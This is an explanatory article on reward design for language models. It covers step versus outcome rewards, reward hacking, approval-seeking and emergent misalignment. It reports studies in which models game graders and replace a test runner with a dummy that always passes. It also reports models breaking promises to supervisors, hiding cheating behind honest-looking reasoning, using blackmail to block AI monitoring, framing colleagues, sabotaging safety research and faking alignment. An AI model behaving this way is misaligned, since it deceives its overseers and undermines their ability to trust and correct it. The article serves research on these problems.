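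The outcome-reward model in the table is also a learned grader. After each step, it predicts whether the final answer will be right. It was trained without step labels, but its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the network than working out the answer. Reinforcement learning on this model's scores therefore removed much of the faulty reasoning without any step labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not carry over from mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, to tasks where bad behaviour helps. For example, manipulating a user may raise the user's satisfaction rating.

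In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with GPT-4 and the harder problems of the MATH dataset. Their labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current step-reward model rated highly, because the model must have missed a mistake in each one. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random.

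Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its individual steps were correct. GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the highest-scoring solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time. Solutions chosen by an outcome-reward model had the right answer less often, and the gap grew with the number of solutions to choose from. Smaller reward models also performed better with step labels than with outcome labels when trained on identical sets of solutions, which rules out a difference in those solutions as the cause.

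Uesato and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between outcome and step labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the number of labels, since Uesato's team had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. In the curves from Lightman's team, a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, and larger numbers of step labels work better.

Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels produce a better judge of finished solutions than outcome labels do. They graded the solutions the judge chose by their final answers, and they did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. OpenAI described the work more broadly, as training a model by rewarding each correct step.

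### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping step rewards

Training R1-Zero with rewards for verifiably correct answers raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for either.

DeepSeek had also tried step rewards but gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project, lists the reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step-reward model is also prone to reward hacking and needs its own retraining pipeline.

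The objection about reward hacking applies to any learned grader, and *DeepSeek-R1* rejects outcome-reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason. DeepSeek did use learned reward models for helpfulness and safety on general questions, whose answers no rule could check. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

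DeepSeek did reward features of the reasoning that a simple rule could measure. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek gave R1 an extra reward equal to the share of words in the target language. The reward slightly lowered R1's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to read. A program can count words in a language but can't check an arbitrary step of an argument written in prose, so for now most step rewards depend on a learned grader. DeepSeek's account is good evidence that such graders are difficult to use at scale, though it describes one company's early attempts and gives no measurements.

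### Padding, merging and "Thank you"

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied the hacking in *Stop Summation*. They trained a step-reward model on the labels Lightman and colleagues released and used its scores to train three small Qwen models. Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, and when they did this, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. The step-reward model gave high scores to preliminary thoughts about a problem, so the language model learned to write those instead of solving the problem.

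The effect of adding up scores is easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose a step-reward model gives 0.9 to any step that looks fine and 0.1 to a wrong one:

| Response | Sum | Average | Product | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution in 4 steps | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| 4 steps, one of them wrong | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| The same, padded with 10 trivial steps | 11.8 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
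| "Thank you." | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

If step rewards are summed, a wrong solution with padding scores much higher than a correct one. The model is then like the agent that could earn more reward by pacing the corridor than by taking the coin. Averaging the rewards lessens the problem, but padding still reduces the effect of a mistake on the score.

Cheng and colleagues therefore score a solution by its worst step. If $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the step rewards and step $w$ has the lowest, the return from step $t$ is

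$$G_t=\begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

Steps after the worst one add no reward, so padding a solution with extra steps no longer increases the total. In practice, the method still sums the rewards but first multiplies each reward $r_i$ by a weight proportional to $e^{-r_i/T}$. When $T$ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step.

This version trained stably for more than 200 training steps. The best model trained on step rewards alone averaged 49.3 on the five benchmarks, against 48.3 for one trained on checked answers, and training with step rewards needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. But every model trained on step rewards alone eventually learned another exploit, which was to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. Scoring by the worst step doesn't help here because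 a reply without any mathematics contains no mathematical mistake, as the bottom row of the table shows. The step-reward model processes text from left to right, so it cannot take into account that nothing follows.

Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems mostly fixed this and raised the average to 53.3. That average needs some caution because nine tenths of its five-point lead over answer checks alone came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score was 82.5, compared with 60.0 for answer checks. For the general-purpose Qwen model of the same size, the lead was 3.8 points and more evenly spread. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the steps became sounder.

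Other ways of combining the scores can also be exploited. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models split simple operations into many tiny steps when the reward included the average step score. When the reward divided by the number of steps and did not penalize wrong ones, they put the whole solution into one step and scored one out of one. Some appended an unrelated problem they had already solved, and the grader marked that instead of the real one. Their training reward was at its maximum while their test accuracy was near zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct as a possible step reward. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product in the table. None is above zero, so an extra step never raises the total, and the best reply is very short.

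Answer checks can also fail. One of Cheng and colleagues' runs used both outcome and step rewards, with the step rewards doubled. Long, highly repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates.

Lightman and colleagues did not run into these problems with a step-reward model trained on the same labels because they used it to choose the best of 1,860 solutions, which can make a given kind of response at most 1,860 times as common. If a model answers a mathematics problem with "Thank you" once in a million attempts, that reply will rarely be among the 1,860, let alone be chosen. Training has no such limit, because each update makes the exploit more common in the next batch. Uesato and colleagues did train on step scores, but they treated each step as a separate episode, so extra steps added nothing to a total. They also stopped after five rounds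 and kept the most accurate model.

The same problem appears in longer tasks. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model edits videos over many turns and a judge rewards good habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting. With a fixed weight on these step rewards, the model overused the habits until it ran out of turns. The system cut off 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% under outcome rewards alone. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem, and the model still reflected more often than under the fixed weight. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) instead recommends making credit for steps depend on whether the task succeeds.

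### Right answers by wrong reasoning

Outcome rewards avoid most of these exploits but can leave much bad reasoning uncorrected. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) tested models trained with outcome rewards on 146 olympiad problems. The models answered 117 correctly, but human reviewers found the reasoning sound in only 49.6% of those. In one of the three groups of problems, none of the 13 right answers had sound reasoning. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), between 50% and 69% of the right answers from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters relied on flawed reasoning. That study did not compare training methods, so its results do not show whether outcome rewards caused the flaws.

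*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after outcome training. It counts a success only if at least one of $K$ attempts has both a right answer and correct reasoning. By this measure, the trained model did better than the original for every $K$ up to 1,024, and the improvement began early in training. The paper also proves a theorem that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning.

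A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let $s$ be the share of a model's solutions that are sound, and let sound solutions reach the right answer with probability $a$ and unsound ones with probability $b$. Among the solutions that earn the reward, the sound share is

$$\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)b},$$

which is larger than $s$ whenever $a$ is larger than $b$. With $s=0.5$, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.2$, it is 82%. An outcome reward then improves the reasoning without ever looking at it.

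On a hard problem with $s=0.01$, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, however, the same formula implies that more than 90% of the rewarded solutions are still unsound. If the model could repeat this selection on large samples, the sound share would reach 88% after three rounds. But at the start, about 85% of batches of 16 solutions would contain no sound solution, so training would often have only lucky guesses to reinforce. If the model meanwhile gets better at guessing or memorizes the answer, $b$ rises to the level of $a$ and sound solutions lose their advantage.

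This would reconcile the 32-billion-parameter result with *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), which used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning behind right answers. The reasoning was better on problems the model could often solve before training, while its quality stayed low throughout on the hard problems the model failed to learn. The studies also apply different standards. An olympiad marker rejects a solution that omits part of the proof, even if everything in it is true, so a figure of 49.6% doesn't mean that half the solutions contain false statements.

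Step rewards don't reliably fix the reasoning either. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on each kind of reward and used GPT-4o to classify its errors. The model made mistakes in arithmetic and derivation when trained on outcome rewards alone, and often contradicted itself when trained on step rewards alone, perhaps because its chains of reasoning were longer and each step only had to look plausible on its own. A mixture of the two produced the fewest catastrophic errors. This is one of the few direct comparisons of how sound the reasoning is after training, but the model is tiny by current standards.

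Even a sound chain of steps may have little to do with how the model found its answer. Uesato and colleagues point out that most of the reasoning may take place inside the network rather than in the text. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) separates two properties: whether someone can verify the answer from the reasoning, and whether the reasoning contributes to the answer. It tests the first by giving a second model the question and the reasoning and having it predict the answer. A step reward could make the text pass that test without changing how the network computes the answer.

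### Rubrics and better graders

A rubric lists what a good solution to a particular problem should contain. For 17×6, it might award points for finding that 7×6 is 42 and for adding this to 60. A model marks the whole solution against the list, so trivial extra steps earn nothing and a solution that says only "Thank you" scores zero.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) proposes rubric rewards to correct sudden jumps to the right answer that nothing earlier in the reasoning justifies. The researchers asked the models for their answers directly, without any reasoning, and traced many of these jumps to answers that the models seemed to recall. They concede that the link to memorization is a correlation, since some of the answers may have been easy to guess. The rubrics were written by a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then filtered manually,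 so the researchers cannot separate the benefit of the rubrics from that of the stronger model. The method also doesn't extend easily to problems that current models cannot solve. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) instead lets the rubrics evolve and uses them to reward the chain of thought itself. Developers rarely reward the chain of thought because doing so is difficult in practice.

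The grader can also reason before it gives a verdict. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that this helps most on difficult problems. These graders tend to be overconfident, with scores that cluster near the extremes. They are also more likely to mark a step as wrong if they have already marked an earlier one as wrong. A training algorithm could exploit these biases as readily as it exploited the weaknesses of older graders.

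The evidence that models exploit step rewards is stronger than the evidence that step rewards improve reasoning. Several teams have watched step rewards rise while accuracy fell, whereas the evidence for sounder reasoning comes mainly from Uesato and colleagues' work on school math problems. When a program can check the answer, it makes sense to keep that check as the main reward and limit the step scores by counting only the worst step, fading them out or making them depend on a correct answer. Exploits then do little harm, and the model may learn faster. Step rewards would be most valuable where no program can check the result, or where a student needs to follow the explanation. Without a program to check the result, however, there is also no answer check to catch a model that has learned to earn step rewards with irrelevant text such as "Happy Birthday".

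### What new problems can show

Behaviour on new tasks is the most direct evidence of the goal a model has learned, but there is little such evidence. Uesato and colleagues tried their models on pre-algebra problems from the MATH dataset. All of them got between 60% and 70% of the answers wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision. Lightman and colleagues used 234 questions from exams newer than the model's training text. Their step-reward model picked a right answer for 72.9% of these and the outcome-reward model for 63.8%, but this tested the reward models, not the model that wrote the solutions. R1 solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training, so it hadn't simply memorized old contests.

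These problems were new, but like new CoinRun levels with the coin still at the right-hand end, they did not distinguish between the goals a model might have learned. A model that works out answers and one that uses any available shortcut would both try to produce the right number. Changing a figure in a well-known problem could separate them, because the remembered answer would then be wrong and a model that relies on recall would tend to give it anyway. Training on such altered problems would penalize recall with an outcome reward alone, just as moving the coin penalized running to the right regardless of where the coin was.

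This test might still miss the errors in 17×6. Suppose the model always gets a result ten too high when it multiplies and ten too low when it adds. Asked for 18×6, it writes "8×6 = 58, 60 + 58 = 108", and the answer is right again. As long as the errors cancel, changing the numbers would not expose the habit, and only a step reward, not an outcome reward, would correct it. The habit causes problems when a new task asks only for 8×6, or when someone relies on a line of the working.

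## Doing the task or satisfying the grader

A language model that writes a wrong step but reaches the right answer earns full reward if the grader checks only the answer. The *grader* is whatever issues the reward, such as a test suite, an answer checker, another model or a person. Every reward comes from a grader, so there is always at least one proxy goal the model could learn, which is to get the grader's approval.

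Unlike "go right", this proxy still earns reward when a designer moves the coin. An agent that wants approval goes to the coin wherever it is, because the grader rewards that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make the comparison with CoinRun and warn that a wider range of training situations may not remove such a goal. An agent that predicts the grader correctly earns full reward in the new situations too. Seeking approval and doing the task lead to different behaviour only where the grader is wrong, and there seeking approval earns more reward.

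### Twenty flawed tasks

Suppose a language model trains on 1,000 coding tasks and earns a reward of 1 for each solution that passes the task's tests. The tests are sound in 980 tasks, but each of the other 20 has one wrong test that can be passed only with a shortcut, such as code that recognizes the test and returns the answer it accepts. An honest policy that solves every task properly earns 980. An approval-seeking policy does the same work on the sound tasks but takes the shortcut on the other 20, so it earns 1,000.

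The flawed tasks make up 2% of the total, the same share of levels that was enough to turn Langosco and colleagues' agents towards the coin. But the flawed tasks push the policy away from the intended goal.

More frequent reward from the same grader doesn't make the honest policy earn more than the approval-seeking one. Suppose each task has ten tests and the grader gives 0.1 for each one passed. The honest policy now earns 0.9 on a flawed task, for a total of 998, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 2. But the gap can't change sign however finely the grader divides its reward, because an approval-seeking policy is by definition one that earns as much reward from this grader as it can. The designer has to change what the grader rewards or which tasks it grades.

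One option is to add an independent check, such as a reviewer who reads the code. In the table, a shortcut earns −1 instead of 1 if the reviewer catches it. The middle column shows results for a policy with a fixed habit of taking shortcuts, and the last column shows results for a policy that can predict which shortcuts the reviewer will miss.

| Change to training | Honest policy | Shortcut on every flawed task | Shortcut only where it pays |
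|---|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 for each test passed | 998 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flawed tasks removed | 980 | 980 | 980 |
| Flawed tests corrected | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer catches 16 of 20 shortcuts | 980 | 968 | 984 |
| Reviewer catches all 20 | 980 | 960 | 980 |

If the flawed tasks are removed or corrected, doing the task and satisfying the grader earn the same reward. Training then favours neither goal, and inductive bias determines which one the agent learns. With the reviewer, a policy that cheats habitually earns less reward than one that does the task, but a policy that can predict what the reviewer will miss still earns the most, unless the reviewer misses nothing. Byrnes argues similarly in *Reward Function Design* that a learner can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying, and he expects the AI to learn to avoid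 getting caught.

An approval-seeking policy will sometimes predict the reviewer wrongly, and each mistake lowers its reward. A good check that is hard to predict can therefore push training somewhat in the intended direction. A developer can also keep such a check out of training and use it only to measure how often the model cheats.

The example favors the honest policy by assuming that it solves every sound task. If it solved only 90% of them, it would earn 882, and a model that could rewrite the tests could earn more by cheating on sound tasks too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave models write access to both their solutions and the tests. Models that could solve the problems honestly switched to exploits that took less effort and earned a high reward.

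### Whether models learn to seek approval

A model won't necessarily adopt approval as a goal just because seeking approval gets more reward. Some researchers think reward is too abstract a target for a policy to learn by default. A policy's inputs are text, code or images, and they usually don't include the reward, which comes later and is used only to update the network. Goals about things the policy can observe should be easier to learn, much as people care about their children but hardly at all about their genes. It's also unclear what reward would mean outside training, when none is given. On this view, training might eventually produce a policy that pursues reward, but it would produce other goals first. Turner similarly argues that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal.

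One reply is that a language model doesn't have to discover the concept of a grader, because it has already learned about tests, graders and reinforcement learning from text. Flawed tasks also repeatedly give less reward to a model that aims only to do the task. However, narrow habits, such as returning the expected answer when a test looks wrong, could earn nearly as much reward as a general goal of getting approval.

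*Fitness-Seekers*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, groups the motives that could earn the highest reward into three families. A model might want reward or something close to it. It might want something in the distant future and earn reward to get it. Or it might have a collection of habits that together score well. Redwood Research thinks the first family is plausible because it needs only one simple goal and no reasoning about the distant future. Models from all three families could behave almost identically in training.

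The timing of rewards does matter within the first family. An algorithm reinforces each action according to its return, which is the total reward from that action onwards. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, the return is the same for every action in the episode. A model whose goal is a high reward for the whole episode then behaves exactly like one whose goal is a high return for its current action alone. Rewards at several steps can make the two behave differently and favour the narrower goal. According to Redwood Research, developers could do this deliberately with MONA, and the result might be safer because a model could hardly seize power with one action. But both goals are kinds of approval-seeking, so using denser rewards this way only affects which kind the model learns.

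Højmark and colleagues tested whether models act on their beliefs about graders. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a behaviour $f$ and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were swapped. The second authority matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy does $f$, the gap

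$$R(\text{grader wants } f)-R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

is positive when the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, never how a model behaved, so the copies couldn't simply imitate them.

The researchers applied this to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. At an early stage of training, it broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 points to 78. The late model broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read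 any documents, so most of the late-stage gap came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar result. The team also tried harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 evaluations, the model followed the grader more as training went on, while its choices between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

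These results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the team had to revise its documents many times before the method worked reliably. The team tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations.

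Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how their evaluation was scored.

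These findings make it hard to argue that graders are too abstract for current models to take into account, but they don't show that approval is the models' final goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that pleases the grader to protect some other goal, and the strength of the effect varied with the task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment seen so far as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like an effort to do well in training and evaluations. The evidence therefore counts more against the prediction that models will ignore reward than against the objection that reward is an unlikely final goal.

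### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also learn to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to exploit the company's coding environments. As later researchers summarize it, the models went on to cooperate with malicious actors, sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. This is an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations.

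Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They took 103 coding problems, made the tests wrong and described some possible exploits in the prompt. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. These models also scored higher on a set of misalignment tests, while models trained on a version without the loopholes did not. In one test, the model could use blackmail to block the introduction of a system for monitoring AI. In another, a trading assistant could frame a human colleague to expand its own role.

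Neither act would earn more reward from a test suite, so approval-seeking alone doesn't explain them. The models seem to have generalized from "I cheat on tests" to broader bad character, probably because human writing links the two.

Other teams found less of this. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models consistently learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time, but their average rates across all the misalignment tests were only 12.8% and 10.0%. Models still cheated when the team penalised them for drifting too far from the original model. Their written reasoning then described an honest attempt at the problem, so a developer who looked for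 cheating only in the reasoning would have missed it.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no misalignment beyond the cheating itself. They trained two open models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on varied programming tasks without telling them about any exploits. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and in one environment it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but they scored about zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests, apart from one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Wider misalignment did not appear even when the prompt called cheating "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable" while training kept rewarding it.

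The difference is hard to explain. Both models can become broadly misaligned, as they did when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking, which Anthropic used, may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. Jose and Stastny got the effect without such documents, but their prompts did describe the exploits. Training on a few exploits that always work might also lead a model to see itself as a cheater in general, while training on many different ones might teach it separate tricks.

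Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks with only a weak drive to use them. On new tasks, the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, whereas a model with a strong desire for reward would have kept looking. Højmark and colleagues reached a different conclusion about two reward hackers that Redwood Research had trained from the same two base models. Changing which way of writing lists the grader preferred affected the models' behaviour much more after they had learned to cheat than before. The resulting difference in behaviour rose from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The documents used in this test mentioned none of the exploits the models had practised, so the researchers infer a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

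Both results could be right. A model that knows which style the grader favours can write a list in that style with little effort. Searching an unfamiliar computer for the file that determines the score takes persistence, which the models mostly lacked. A model may therefore act on what it already knows about a grader's preferences without working hard to find out more.

### Permission to cheat

*Inoculation prompting* makes the intended task match the reward, whereas the remedies in the table do the reverse. During training, the developer tells the model that the shortcut is allowed, for example with Jose and Stastny's instruction "Your only goal is to pass the tests." In the 1,000 coding tasks, a model that follows this instruction takes the 20 shortcuts and earns a reward of 1,000, as much as one that seeks approval. It no longer has to disobey anyone to earn the full reward. After training,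 the developer removes the instruction and hopes that the model stops taking shortcuts.

In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with such instructions still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never cheated. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, inoculation was also one of three measures that worked in Anthropic's study, along with preventing the cheating and adding varied safety training based on human feedback.

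The same kinds of cheating can thus lead to different behaviour elsewhere, depending on what the model takes cheating to mean. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the instruction makes the model show the unwanted trait from the start, so training has less to teach it and changes it less. Only instructions with a suitable meaning work. This explanation of the effect predicts that an instruction will help more if it makes an untrained model misbehave more, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that earlier work found this pattern. Some of the instructions it tested often failed to produce the bad behaviour, perhaps because the models refused. A request to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

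The method doesn't always work. *Inoculation Prompting* found that some of the unwanted behaviour still appeared, very rarely, when the instruction was removed. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit, and average misalignment was highest with an instruction that asked the model to cheat. In a discussion of the work, they agreed that low rates and wide error bars made this hard to interpret.

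Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. After this training, the model endorsed reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its combined scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents.

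Training on documents could still create a new association. Jose and Stastny trained a model on texts that linked reward hackers with judging actions by their consequences, and the model made more such judgements after it learned to cheat. They think the failed inoculation had to override an existing link between cheating and bad character, and may even have strengthened that link. A model's stated opinion of cheating is therefore a poor predictor of what it will learn from cheating.

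### Too much updating or too little

If the grader has flaws, a developer could stop training before the model learns to exploit them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers this for a future AI with two learning processes, one that improves its picture of the world and one that adjusts its desires to fit the reward. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires match what the reward function actually rewards, including its mistakes. If human praise is part of the reward, the AI may learn to want praise even when it has to force people to give it.

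Stopping the second process early avoids some of this but leaves the goal less certain. The AI's desires then depend on the order of its experiences and on how it generalizes to situations where no reward will correct it. For example, if the coding model's training stops after only sound tasks, whether it prefers doing the task or getting approval is partly luck.

Continuing is also dangerous if developers train against the evidence of misalignment. Redwood Research proposes an "honest test", in which developers actually give a model control over its own reward inside an isolated system. A model that wants reward should take the reward, even though this reveals its goal. But if developers then train the model not to, it may just learn to distrust the test or hide what it wants. A model whose goal is to remain in use would be particularly hard to catch, because it would give up reward to avoid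 being replaced. Developers who keep seeing warning signs would have to choose between using a visibly misaligned model, training the signs away, and falling behind their competitors.

It is uncertain how well Byrnes's picture fits language models, which don't have a separate process for adjusting desires. The o3 results are at least consistent with the danger of too much updating, since the model followed the grader more as training went on. Yudelson and Ivanov's models may illustrate the danger of too little, because the researchers cannot rule out that longer or better training would have turned the models' toolkit of tricks into a consistent desire for reward.

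Byrnes thinks that stopping all updates at a fixed time is too crude and that stopping only some of them could work better. His example is human compassion. On his account, people learn to recognize suffering when others are present, and the brain doesn't unlearn this when they are absent. Someone can therefore care about a distant stranger whose suffering will never affect them. Byrnes does not claim to know how to build this into an AI, and even with selective updating, the AI would still have to extend its goals to unfamiliar situations.

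In the coding example, the developer could do a modest version of this by skipping the update whenever the tests accept a solution but the independent reviewer rejects it. This has the same effect as removing those tasks from training. However, the reviewer who catches 16 of the 20 shortcuts would miss the other four, and the model would still earn reward for them.
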